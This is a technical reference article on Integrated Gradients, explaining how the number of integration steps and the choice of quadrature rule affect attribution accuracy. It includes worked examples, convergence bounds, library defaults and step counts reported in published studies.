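# Integrated Gradients and the number of integration steps: why the scores level off and when more steps stop helping

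## What Integrated Gradients computes

Integrated Gradients (IG) estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. Given a photograph that a network labels "fireboat", IG gives each pixel a number, which is positive if the pixel raised the score for that label and negative if the pixel lowered it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on photographs, retinal scans, text and molecules. The definition contains an integral that nobody can solve on paper for an ordinary network, so software approximates it with a sum over a finite number of points, and the user chooses how many.

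### Why the gradient alone fails

This task is called feature attribution. A model F takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the features, and returns a single number. An attribution method returns n scores that divide the credit for that number among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes this task from explanation in general, which can also take the form of examples or rules, and from causal analysis, which concerns how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Attribution scores can be interpreted causally only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

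A classifier returns a number for each class, so the user first has to choose which one to use as F. The network computes a raw score for each class, called the logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. F can be either the logit or the probability of the chosen class. The TensorFlow tutorial on IG uses the probability of "fireboat", while much of the research literature uses the logit. The two choices generally give different scores for the same photograph, regardless of the number of steps.

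In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its value. In a deep network, the closest equivalent to a coefficient is the gradient, the rate at which F changes when one feature changes slightly. But the gradient describes the model only near one input, where F may be flat.

Sundararajan and colleagues show the problem with a network of one variable. It uses a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common building block that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0:

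f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function equals x below x = 1 and stays at 1 from x = 1 onward. With a starting point of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. There is only one feature, so it must account for the whole rise. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient times the input is also 0.

Real networks do this too. An earlier paper, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), examined a photograph that an image classifier labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so the classification did not need most of the pixels with large gradients.

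### The integral along a path

In the one-variable example, the gradient was 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and zero after that. IG therefore adds up the gradient along the whole path from a reference input, called the baseline and written x′, to the actual input. The baseline is meant to represent the absence of any signal. It is usually a black picture for images and often an embedding of zeros for text, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. A different baseline gives different scores, which is easy to mistake for an effect of the number of steps.

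From the baseline, IG moves to the input in a straight line. The point at path position α is x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. With a black baseline, the point at α = 0.3 is simply the photograph at 30 percent of its brightness. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The expression in square brackets, called the integrand, is the gradient for feature i as a function of α. The integral averages the integrand over the path, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's total change along the path. In the example, x = 2α along the path, so the integrand is 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5 and the feature changes by 2, so the score is 1, which is the full rise in the output.

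The formula predates deep learning. Economists call it the Aumann–Shapley method, which splits the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands.

### Completeness and linearity

The scores in the example add up to the rise in the output (trivially, as there is only one). This holds in general, and the name for it is completeness:

IG₁(x) + … + IGₙ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

By the chain rule, the integrands, each multiplied by its feature's change from baseline to input, sum to the slope of F along the path. Integrating that slope gives the total change in F, so the scores sum to the difference between F at the input and F at the baseline.

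The 2017 paper assumes only that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Their proof requires that F have bounded steepness and be differentiable at almost every point *of the path*. Common networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail in special cases. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line x₁ = x₂, so the condition fails if the path runs along that line.

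IG is also linear. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, aF₁ + bF₂, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores, because differentiation and integration both preserve weighted sums. So a feature's score for the difference between two logits is its score for the first logit minus its score for the second.

Neither property determines what an individual score means. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller of the two along the straight path. Shapley–Shubik, a method from the cost-sharing literature, gives each of them ½, which also adds up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who supply the example, call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The model still depends on x₂ despite its score of 0, since lowering x₂ from 3 to 0.5 halves the output.

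*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about this sort of case. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, any method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. The result applies to the exact integral, so approximating the integral more accurately does not avoid the problem.

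### The sum that replaces the integral

The 2017 paper replaces the integral with the average of the gradient at m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, summed over k = 1, …, m

Here m is the number of steps. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the computation grows in proportion to m. The difference between this sum and the true integral is the quadrature error. Captum's PyTorch implementation of Integrated Gradients uses a different rule by default, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces the points unevenly and gives them unequal weights.

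The one-variable example is small enough to work out by hand. With m evenly spaced steps the points are x = 2/m, 4/m, and so on up to 2, and only the points below 1 contribute. (At the kink itself, x = 1, the slope is undefined; the figures below take it as 0, the usual convention in software.)

| Steps (m) | Points with slope 1 | Score | Quadrature error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
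| 5 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 50 | 24 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| 500 | 249 | 0.996 | −0.004 |

With a single step, Integrated Gradients is just the gradient at the input multiplied by the distance from the baseline to the input, so it has the same problem it was designed to fix. With more steps the score approaches 1, but unevenly. It is the same at 5 steps and at 10, still a fifth short of 1, so two equal results in a row are weak evidence that the sum has converged.

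Completeness provides a different check: the scores should sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, which can be computed in advance with only two evaluations of the model. The completeness error is the gap between the computed sum and this difference. With one feature it equals the quadrature error, but with thousands it is the sum of their separate errors, which can cancel when they have opposite signs.

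For ordinary networks, no formula gives in advance the number of steps needed to make the error vanish. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained such a formula for a graph network built entirely from polynomial operations, which make the integrand a polynomial of known degree. With L of their building blocks, 2^(L−1) well-placed points give the integral exactly, up to rounding, so four blocks need eight points. The network can't use ReLU or the standard normalization layers, so the method doesn't help someone who already has a trained network of the usual kind.

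### Three curves that flatten

Papers on IG use "saturation", "plateau" and "convergence" for several different things. Each appears as a curve that rises and then flattens, but the quantities on the axes differ.

Output saturation is the flattening of the curve when the model's output is plotted against α. In the one-variable example, it sets in at α = 0.5. In the photographs that Sundararajan and colleagues examined in 2016, it mostly set in by about α = 0.2. Output saturation depends on the model, the input and the baseline, not on the sum used to approximate the integral.

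In this reference, "plateau" means the flat part of the curve of scores against the step count m. Researchers measure it in two main ways. One is to compare the scores with those from a much larger step count. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) took the average absolute difference from a 300-step result for the image classifier AlexNet and settled on 128 steps. The other is to double the step count repeatedly and compare the scores after each doubling. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026), which attributes a weather model's forecasts to its input fields, correlated the scores at m steps with those at 2m and found that the pattern held steady from m = 4. However, the completeness error at 4 steps exceeded 5 percent for some forecasts. Correlation ignores overall scale, so the pattern can stop changing while the scores are still too small or too large.

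The third curve also has m on the horizontal axis, but its vertical axis shows a measure of how good or useful the explanation is. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) plots several quality scores for an image classifier at 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and reports that they improve as steps are added. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), such a measure levels off almost at once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used a variant of IG to find the connections inside a small language model, GPT-2 small, that carry out a given task. On the three tasks where they varied the step count, the sets of connections found with more than 2 steps all preserved the model's behaviour about equally well. But the scores of individual connections were still poor estimates of the effect of swapping out each connection directly, and their ranking tended to match the one from those direct tests less well than a plain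 gradient method's ranking did.

This kind of curve can also look flat at low step counts before the scores have settled. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), the main result, a difference in attribution similarity, was 0.10 with both 2 and 3 steps, 0.31 with 4, and 0.26 with the 7 steps used in the main analysis. Stopping at 3 steps because the last two values agreed would have meant reporting less than half of the effect.

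If the output does nearly all its rising before α = 0.2, only 10 of 50 evenly spaced steps land where the rise happens. The other 40 can still affect the scores, because the output is flat whenever the features' contributions cancel in total, even if the separate gradients are large. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that the gradients in this flat region often stay large enough to dominate the final scores. More steps make that part of the integral more accurate but don't remove its influence. The quality measures help determine how much quadrature error a given use can tolerate.

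### Fifty steps or five hundred

Someone who has computed scores with 50 steps most likely used the software's default, which is 50 in both Captum and the function built in the TensorFlow tutorial. But the tutorial uses 240 steps for its fireboat image and notes that accurate results can take thousands. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 500 steps for three language models and 1,000 for a fourth. Someone with 50-step scores therefore has some reason to wonder whether to run 500.

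The second run would need ten times as many gradient evaluations, which is little extra computation for one photograph but a lot for a large language model and ten thousand prompts. It can reduce the quadrature error, but it will not move the baseline or change where the model's output goes flat. In the example of min(x₁, x₂), it would return the same 0 for x₂. Whether to run it depends on how far the 50-step scores are from the integral and whether an error of that size could change the conclusion the person wants to draw from them.

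## Choosing a summation rule

Scores level off as the number of steps, m, grows because the sum converges to the integral. Once m is large enough, every sum is close to the integral, so adding steps barely changes the score. This happens for any model whose integrand is bounded and has a finite number of jumps, even if the model's output doesn't go flat along the path. How soon the scores level off depends on where the points are placed and how rough the integrand is.

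The function F(x) = x³, with baseline 0 and input 1, has no output saturation at all, since it is steepest at the input. Its gradient is 3x² and x = α along the path, so the integrand is 3α². The integral is 1, which matches the rise in the output. The sum that Sundararajan and colleagues use gives

(1/m) × Σ 3(k/m)² = 1 + 3/(2m) + 1/(2m²), summed over k = 1, …, m

The score is 1.155 at 10 steps and 1.015 at 100. An 11th step lowers it by 0.0145, and a 101st by only 0.00015. Between 10 and 100 steps, the effect of one more step therefore shrinks almost a hundredfold, while the error shrinks only tenfold. In general, when the error after m steps is about c/m, one more step changes the score by about c/m², so the curve looks flat well before the score is accurate.

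### Five rules

Write g(α) for the integrand. Each rule evaluates g at a few path positions, multiplies the values by fixed weights that add up to 1, and sums them. Multiplying the total by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives the score. Four of the rules cut the path into m equal intervals:

- The right sum uses g at the far end of each interval, at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. It includes the input and leaves out the baseline. This is the formula from the 2017 paper.
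- The left sum uses the near end, at α = 0, 1/m, …, (m−1)/m, so it includes the baseline and leaves out the input.
- The midpoint rule uses the middle of each interval, at α = 1/(2m), 3/(2m) and so on.
- The trapezoid rule averages the left and right sums. It needs m + 1 points, and the first and last have half the weight of the others.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses unequally spaced points. Each of the m points has a position and a weight to choose, which gives 2m free numbers, the same as the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree 2m − 1. With the right choices, the sum is exact for every polynomial up to that degree. The points are closer together near both ends of the path and farther apart in the middle. With 50 points, 15 lie below α = 0.2, where even spacing would put 10.

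For x³, the left sum is 1 − 3/(2m) + 1/(2m²). Averaging it with the right sum cancels the 3/(2m) term, so the trapezoid rule gives 1 + 1/(2m²). The midpoint rule gives 1 − 1/(4m²). Two-point Gauss–Legendre, with points at α ≈ 0.211 and 0.789 and weights of ½, gives exactly 1 because it is exact for polynomials up to degree 3 and the integrand, 3α², has degree 2.

| Rule | Score for x³ at m = 10 | m needed for 5% | m needed for 1% |
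|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.855 | 30 | 150 |
| Right | 1.155 | 31 | 151 |
| Trapezoid | 1.005 | 4 | 8 |
| Midpoint | 0.9975 | 3 | 5 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 1 | 2 | 2 |

So the plateau for the same function and the same path can begin at 2 steps or at 150, depending on the rule.

### How fast the error shrinks

A bound for the left and right sums requires only the total variation of g, written V: the total distance that g travels up and down as α goes from 0 to 1. If g rises by 3 and then falls by 1, V is 4. Within one interval, the sum uses a single value of g in place of all the others, and none of the others can differ from it by more than the variation of g inside that interval. Each interval has width 1/m, so the error of the integral is at most V/m. In the midpoint rule, each half of an interval contributes its own variation times a width of only 1/(2m), which halves the bound to V/(2m).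 The trapezoid rule has the same bound of V/(2m). (For the error of a feature's score, multiply by the size of xᵢ − x′ᵢ.)

*An extension of Koksma's inequality* (Lind, 2020) gives the general version for any equally weighted points. The error is at most V times the star discrepancy, which measures how unevenly the points cover the path. The star discrepancy is the largest difference, over all α, between α and the share of points below α. It is 1/m for left and right points and 1/(2m) for midpoints, which is the lowest possible value for m points. So if only g's total variation is known, midpoints give the lowest guaranteed error bound of any m equally weighted points.

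If g is smooth, the midpoint and trapezoid rules have errors much smaller than V/(2m). Over a short interval a smooth curve is almost a straight line, and both rules are exact for straight lines, so only the curvature causes an error. Let C be the largest absolute value of the second derivative of g. The error is at most C/(12m²) for the trapezoid rule and C/(24m²) for the midpoint rule. For x³, the second derivative of g is 6 everywhere, so the bounds are 1/(2m²) and 1/(4m²), which are exactly the errors in the example. Using ten times as many steps makes the error of either rule a hundred times smaller, but makes the error of a right sum only ten times smaller.

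Gauss–Legendre converges even faster on smooth functions. *Faster Training of Neural ODEs Using Gauß-Legendre Quadrature* (2023) gives an error bound for m points that is proportional to the 2m-th derivative of the function. For five points on a path of length 1, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹³ times the tenth derivative. The bound is useless if g has no tenth derivative or has an extremely large one.

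### Networks with ReLUs

In an ordinary ReLU network, the logit is a linear function of the input, with a constant gradient, as long as no ReLU switches on or off. When a ReLU switches somewhere along the path, the linear function changes and the gradient can jump. So g is a step function, with flat pieces separated by jumps. Anyone able to find all the jumps could compute the integral exactly, using one gradient per piece. If F is the softmax probability instead of the logit, the pieces are curved, but the jumps remain.

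The straight-line argument fails where the gradient jumps, and the error is then of order 1/m again in general. No placement of the points avoids this for every network. Any m points leave a gap of at least 1/(m+1) somewhere on the path, and a jump of height J can sit anywhere in that gap without changing any computed gradient. Moving the jump within the gap can change the integral by J/(m+1) while the sum stays the same, so for some position of the jump the error is at least J/(2(m+1)).

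Gauss–Legendre has the same limit. Xiang and Bornemann (2012), in *On the convergence rates of Gauss and Clenshaw-Curtis quadrature*, showed that how fast it converges depends on how smooth the integrand is, although they had only numerical evidence for the roughest functions. Diethelm (2013), in *Error Bounds for the Numerical Integration of Functions with Limited Smoothness*, pointed out that the bounds already followed from a 1955 theorem by Géza Freud. The error is of order 1/m if g has finite total variation, and of order 1/m² if g has no jumps and its slope has finite total variation. Diethelm shows that rules with equal intervals, such as the midpoint and trapezoid rules, have the same two rates.

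The one-variable network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is a convenient test, with the input at 3 instead of 2. The output still rises from 0 to 1, so the correct score is 1, but g now drops from 1 to 0 at α = 1/3.

| Rule | Score at m = 10 | Score at m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trapezoid | 1.05 | 0.975 |
| Midpoint | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 1.057 | 1.047 |

Two Gauss–Legendre points were exact for x³, but here the error is nearly 5 percent with 20 points, barely better than with 10. Near the jump at α = 1/3, Gauss–Legendre points are about 1.5 times as far apart as evenly spaced points. The midpoint rule's result is 10 percent too low with 10 steps and 5 percent too high with 20. Its error from a single jump is the jump's height times the distance from the jump to the nearest interval boundary, and that distance can grow as m increases.

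The left and right sums are still worth avoiding on a ReLU network. They differ by exactly (g(1) − g(0))/m, so whenever the gradient at the input differs from the gradient at the baseline, at least one of them is wrong by at least half that amount. The trapezoid rule removes this error by averaging the two sums, and the midpoint rule largely avoids it. The remaining errors come from individual jumps in the gradient. A real network has thousands of these jumps, in both directions and at scattered positions, so their errors partly cancel.

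*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) used a left sum on ResNet-18, an image classifier with ReLUs, and small photographs of birds. The path was a curve from a generative model instead of a straight line, so the percentages it reports do not carry over to IG.

| Steps | Relative completeness error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 11.65% |
| 50 | 5.34% |
| 100 | 2.98% |
| 200 | 1.34% |

Using 20 times as many steps made the error about 14 times smaller. That is close to the factor of 20 expected at a 1/m rate and far from the factor of 400 expected at a 1/m² rate. But a left sum would converge at about this rate on a smooth model too, so the experiment doesn't show whether the jumps or the choice of rule caused the slow convergence.

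Many language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which is roughly a ReLU with a rounded corner. Their integrands have no true jumps, and the 1/m² rate eventually applies, but m may have to be large first. If the gradient changes sharply within 1 percent of the path, the change acts like a jump until the points are closer together than that, which takes more than 100 evenly spaced steps. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) cites an argument by Smilkov and colleagues that the gradients of deep networks fluctuate rapidly. Where they do, V and C are both large, and every rule starts converging late.

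### Random positions

Another option is to draw the m positions at random and average the gradients. The standard deviation of the result is of order 1/√m, as Lind notes, so halving the typical error takes four times as many points. For x³ the standard deviation is about 0.894/√m, so reaching 5 percent takes 320 points, compared with 31 steps for the right sum and 4 for the trapezoid rule. Random points also converge more slowly on ReLU networks, where the error of evenly spaced points shrinks as 1/m.

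A compromise is the van der Corput sequence, a fixed list of positions that begins ½, ¼, ¾, ⅛ and fills the path more and more finely. Its error is of order log(m)/m for any g with finite total variation. The user can add points one at a time and keep all the earlier ones. Gauss–Legendre doesn't allow this because increasing m moves almost every point.

Random points do have an advantage in a procedure that computes rough scores thousands of times. Even a single random point gives the right score on average, so the errors cancel. *IGU-LoRA* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on this when fine-tuning large language models. It applies IG to the model's weights instead of its inputs, to decide which parts of the update should get more capacity. A trapezoid sum with N intervals would need N + 1 gradients for every batch of training examples. *IGU-LoRA* instead uses the gradients at one random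 position inside the path and at the path's two ends for each batch, then averages over M batches. If the integrand is twice differentiable, the paper's theorem bounds the error by a term of order 1/N² from the trapezoid rule plus one of order 1/√M from the sampling.

The theorem can't be right as printed, though. The formula gives the random point a weight of 1/N, which would be correct for one of the N − 1 interior points of the full sum, but here the point represents all of them. If the gradient is constant, the formula returns 2/N of the correct score, no matter how many batches are averaged. Much of this error is a common factor, which cancels in the ratio that Cui and colleagues use to rank the weights. But the formula also gives the two ends of the path half of the total weight, and that distortion doesn't cancel.

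### Networks that need only a few points

For certain networks a small, fixed number of gradients gives the integral exactly. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth prove that a single gradient is enough for a ReLU network without bias terms, if the baseline is zero. (Bias terms are the constants that each layer normally adds to its weighted sums.) Doubling the input of such a network doubles every number inside it, so no ReLU switches. On a path that starts at zero, each point is just a scaled-down copy of the input, so no ReLU switches there either. The gradient is therefore the same at every α above 0, and the score is

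IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

This is the gradient times the input, which gave 0 for the saturated example 1 − ReLU(1 − x). That network's bias terms, the two 1s, make its ReLU switch along the path. The proof also covers leaky ReLUs, average pooling and max pooling. It extends to any function with F(αx) = αᵏF(x), where the score is the gradient times the input, divided by k. For x³ at x = 1, k and the gradient are both 3, so a single gradient gives the exact score, 3 × 1 / 3 = 1.

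Removing the bias terms means training the network again without them. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this lowered the share of images with the correct label among the network's top five guesses from 79.2 to 78.5 percent for AlexNet, from 90.4 to 90.3 percent for VGG16, and from 92.6 to 91.1 percent for a version of ResNet-50. The gradient times the input differed from numerically computed IG scores by 79 to 98 percent on average in the ordinary networks, and by at most 1.2 percent in the networks without bias terms.

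Rules that put a point at the baseline are a poor choice for ordinary IG on such a network, because every ReLU receives exactly 0 there and software conventionally returns a gradient of 0. A left sum with m steps therefore gives only (m − 1)/m of the correct value, even though the integrand is constant everywhere else.

The saving matters most when the scores are part of training. Hesse and colleagues trained small networks to predict from 118 medical attributes whether a person would be alive ten years later, with a penalty that pushed the attributions onto fewer features. They compared their single gradient with Expected Gradients, a variant of IG that draws both the path position and the baseline at random. Expected Gradients needed about 32 samples to match the predictions of the network without bias terms, and did slightly better with more. For a ResNet-50, a training step took 1.12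 seconds with 32 samples and 0.0086 seconds with the single gradient. The single-gradient method requires a zero baseline and a network that always outputs 0 for an input of zeros.

Feng and colleagues' APEX, a framework for graph networks, instead makes the integration exact by making the logit a polynomial. Each block of their network uses the activation function z + θz², where θ is learned. Squaring doubles the degree of a polynomial, and the other operations in the block are linear, so they don't raise it. The inputs have degree 1, so after L blocks the logit has degree at most 2^L and its gradient has degree at most 2^L − 1. Along a straight path every feature is a linear function of α, so g is a polynomial in α of degree at most 2^L − 1. Gauss–Legendre with m points is exact up to degree 2m − 1, so m = 2^(L−1) points are enough, which is the number quoted earlier. Unlike the result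 for networks without bias terms, this works for any baseline.

In tests on a four-block network, 8 points reduced the completeness error to the level of rounding error. Evenly spaced sums, the trapezoid rule and Simpson's rule (which fits parabolas to the curve) still had visible errors with so few points. The polynomial networks' accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of ordinary graph networks on four datasets and slightly above it on the fifth. Some needed much longer training, such as 800 passes through the data instead of 100 on a dataset of mutagenic molecules.

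The exact method needed only 8 gradients instead of 50, but its explanations were not noticeably better. When Feng and colleagues ran ordinary IG with 50 points on the same polynomial networks, it did almost as well on tests that delete the highest-scoring nodes or keep only those. The reduction in computation also shrinks with depth, because the bound on the number of points doubles with every block and reaches 512 at ten blocks. The exact method applies only to logits, because softmax is not a polynomial.

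### What the libraries offer

Captum has all five rules, as `riemann_left`, `riemann_right`, `riemann_middle`, `riemann_trapezoid` and `gausslegendre`, and defaults to Gauss–Legendre with 50 steps. Alibi, an explanation library from Seldon, offers the same five, but its version of IG works only with TensorFlow and Keras models. Its API reference also lists Gauss–Legendre as the default, and the example in its documentation uses 50 steps. Xplique, another explanation library, has only the trapezoid rule, which its developers recommend as more accurate than a left sum, and also defaults to 50 steps. PnPXAI's *IntegratedGradients* defaults to 20.

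Captum's developers made Gauss–Legendre the default because it "approximates the fastest". That is true for smooth integrands such as 3α², but a ReLU network's integrand has jumps, and for integrands with jumps Gauss–Legendre has no better guaranteed convergence rate than the midpoint rule. A user with a ReLU network could reasonably choose `riemann_middle`. The default makes more sense for a network with smooth activations, as long as the gradient doesn't change too abruptly along the path.

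The trapezoid option in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods* uses the wrong weights. The code, which a comment in the file describes as copied from Captum, places n points from α = 0 to α = 1 inclusive. That makes n − 1 intervals, so the interior points should each have a weight of 1/(n − 1) and the two end points half of that. The code uses 1/n and 1/(2n) instead, so the weights add up to (n − 1)/n rather than 1. This makes every score too small, by 2 percent at 50 steps. For x³ with 10 points, the code gives 0.906, while the proper trapezoid rule gives 1.006.

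The mistake doesn't affect the ranking of the features, and multiplying the scores by n/(n − 1) corrects it. Without this correction, the error shrinks only at the rate 1/n, even on a smooth model. Because the code may have changed, it is safest to test the installed version on the model F(x) = x, with baseline 0 and input 1. The gradient is 1 everywhere, so any correct rule returns a score of 1, while code with the mistake returns 0.98 at 50 steps.

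## Choosing the number of steps

The convergence rates show how fast the error shrinks as m grows, but not how large it is at 50 or 500 steps. That depends on how much the integrand varies along the path, which nobody knows in advance for an ordinary trained network. So people choose m from experience or by testing.

Sundararajan and colleagues gave the first advice on the number of steps when they introduced the method in 2017. They wrote that 20 to 300 steps were enough in practice to come within 5 percent of the integral. They had no exact integral to compare with, so the 5 percent was presumably a completeness error. They told developers to check completeness and to increase m if the scores did not add up. For a translation system built from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence piece by piece, they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was "highly nonlinear". The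 baseline there set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. These ranges come from a handful of networks and together span 20 to 1,000 steps, so they don't help much with choosing a number for another network.

### Exact scores for a ReLU network

For ReLU networks, a better way to judge a step count is to compare its scores with the exact ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every point on the path where a ReLU switches on or off. The gradient can change only at these points, so taking one gradient from each piece of the path between them, weighted by the length of the piece, gives the exact scores.

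ExactLine works through the network one layer at a time. A layer of weighted sums maps a straight line to a straight line and adds no switching points. At a ReLU layer, the number entering each unit changes linearly along the path, from q at the baseline to r at the input. If q and r have opposite signs, the unit switches at α = q/(q − r). These points cut the path into pieces. Within each piece the layer's output is again a straight line, so the algorithm can repeat the procedure at the next layer.

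The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that scores loan applications. One of its outputs is ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3), with income in thousands of dollars. The baseline is a 20-year-old earning $30,000, and the input is a 30-year-old earning $50,000. The number entering the ReLU rises from −1 to 2, so the ReLU switches on at α = 1/3. Before that point both gradients are 0, and after it they are −1.7 for age and 1 for income. The exact scores are 10 × ⅔ × (−1.7) ≈ −11.33 for age and 20 × ⅔ × 1 ≈ 13.33 for income. They add up to 2, the rise in the output.

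The upper bound on the number of pieces is of order dˡ for a network with l ReLU layers of d units each, so it grows exponentially with depth. In practice, most units never switch along a given path, and ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. It took over an hour on large ImageNet networks, mainly because of their max-pooling layers. ExactLine requires a piecewise-linear network, so it works for the logits of a ReLU network but not for softmax probabilities or models with smooth activations.

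### How far off the usual step counts were

Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to test the 2017 advice. They computed exact scores for three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using every test image and a black baseline. They then followed the advice by choosing enough steps for a left sum that the scores added up approximately to the output difference, and compared these scores with the exact ones. Separately, they increased the number of steps until the scores came within 5 percent of the exact scores.

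| Network | Mean error when completeness sets m | Left sum: steps for 5% | Right sum: steps for 5% | Trapezoid: steps for 5% | Gradients for exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| convsmall | 24.95% | 137 | 139 | 92 | 2,583 |
| convmedium | 24.05% | 150 | 148 | 92 | 3,579 |
| convbig | 45.34% | 269 | 278 | 223 | 14,065 |

The errors of 24 to 45 percent arose even though the scores added up to approximately the change in the model's output. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so errors in individual scores can easily cancel in the total. The paper gives no tolerance for "approximately", and a stricter check would presumably have led to more steps and smaller errors. The percentages show that the check can miss large errors, but they don't measure how wrong a typical IG explanation is.

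The step counts for 5 percent error needed some care because a sum can land close to the right answer by accident. Sotoudeh and Thakur called these cases "lucky guesses", where 5 steps might give a very accurate result while 4 and 6 gave poor ones. The loan example behaves like this under the midpoint rule, because two-thirds of the points should lie beyond the switch at α = 1/3 and only some step counts allow that split.

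| Steps | Share of points beyond the switch | Error of both scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | −25% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3/4 | +12.5% |
| 5 | 3/5 | −10% |
| 6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 7 | 5/7 | +7.1% |

In the loan example, a search that stopped at the first result within 5 percent would stop at 3 steps. To avoid stopping too early, Sotoudeh and Thakur accepted a step count only if the result also stayed within 5 percent with up to five more steps. Under that rule, the search would choose 9 steps.

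Five extra steps may not always be enough. The error from a switch at path position α repeats roughly every 1/α steps, which is why the zero in the table recurs after three steps. Five extra steps cover a full cycle for a switch at α = 0.2 or later, but a switch at α = 0.05 has a cycle of 20 steps. Many image classifiers change most early on the path, so more than five extra steps would be safer for them.

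The averages also leave out every image that needed more than 1,000 steps, so they are somewhat too low. An average is a poor target because many images need more steps than that. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend running ExactLine on a test set before deployment and choosing m from the results. A sensible choice would be a number that suffices for, say, 95 percent of the images.

Still, the sums needed far fewer gradients than the exact method. With 137 steps on convsmall, each step skips about 19 pieces, and on convbig about 52, but the errors from the skipped jumps partly cancel. The trapezoid rule lowered the average count by a third or more on the two smaller networks but by only 17 percent on convbig, and on every network it was less accurate than the left and right sums for some images. Fifty steps, the usual default in software, is below the average requirement for all three rules on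 all three networks. (Sotoudeh and Thakur did not test Gauss–Legendre.)

### Step counts in recent work

Most researchers have no exact scores to compare with, so they check the completeness error, compare the results from two step counts, or do both. The step counts they choose vary widely.

Lucatelli and colleagues' tool for explaining a weather model is at the low end, with a default of 4 steps, though they advise 8 on a machine with a graphics processor. The baseline is the long-term average weather. For the 50 forecasts with the largest errors, the 4-step scores accounted for a median of 96 percent of the output difference. They also compared 4 steps with 64 on two forecasts of Hurricane Laura. The 64-step scores accounted for 99.99 percent of the difference, while the 4-step scores accounted for 99.4 percent for the temperature forecast and 98.8 percent for the precipitation forecast.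 Only two neighbouring input fields swapped places in the rankings.

Language models seem to need far more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* tried nine step counts from 100 to 1,500. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the completeness error hardly changed beyond 500 steps. For Qwen, it varied more and fell more slowly, so the paper used 1,000 steps for that model. The number of steps needed therefore differed by a factor of two between models, even with the same task and criterion.

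Some papers report only an average error. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026) used 128 steps on a model that detects where fast and slow solar wind meet, and reports a mean completeness error below 0.01. An average can hide a few bad cases, and an error of 0.01 is hard to judge without knowing how much the model's output changes from the baseline to the input. It is 1 percent of a change of 1, but 20 percent of a change of 0.05.

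*Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) applies IG to two graph networks, CGCNN and ALIGNN, that predict a property of porous crystals, and reports how many of the crystals pass a 5 percent limit on the completeness error. The figures below are for the version of IG that attributes a prediction to all parts of a crystal at once, relative to a joint reference for those parts.

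| Network | Steps | Crystals within 5% | Error that 95% of crystals stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGCNN | 256 | 96.4% | 3.7% |
| CGCNN | 512 | 99.2% | 0.5% |
| ALIGNN | 256 | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| ALIGNN | 512 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

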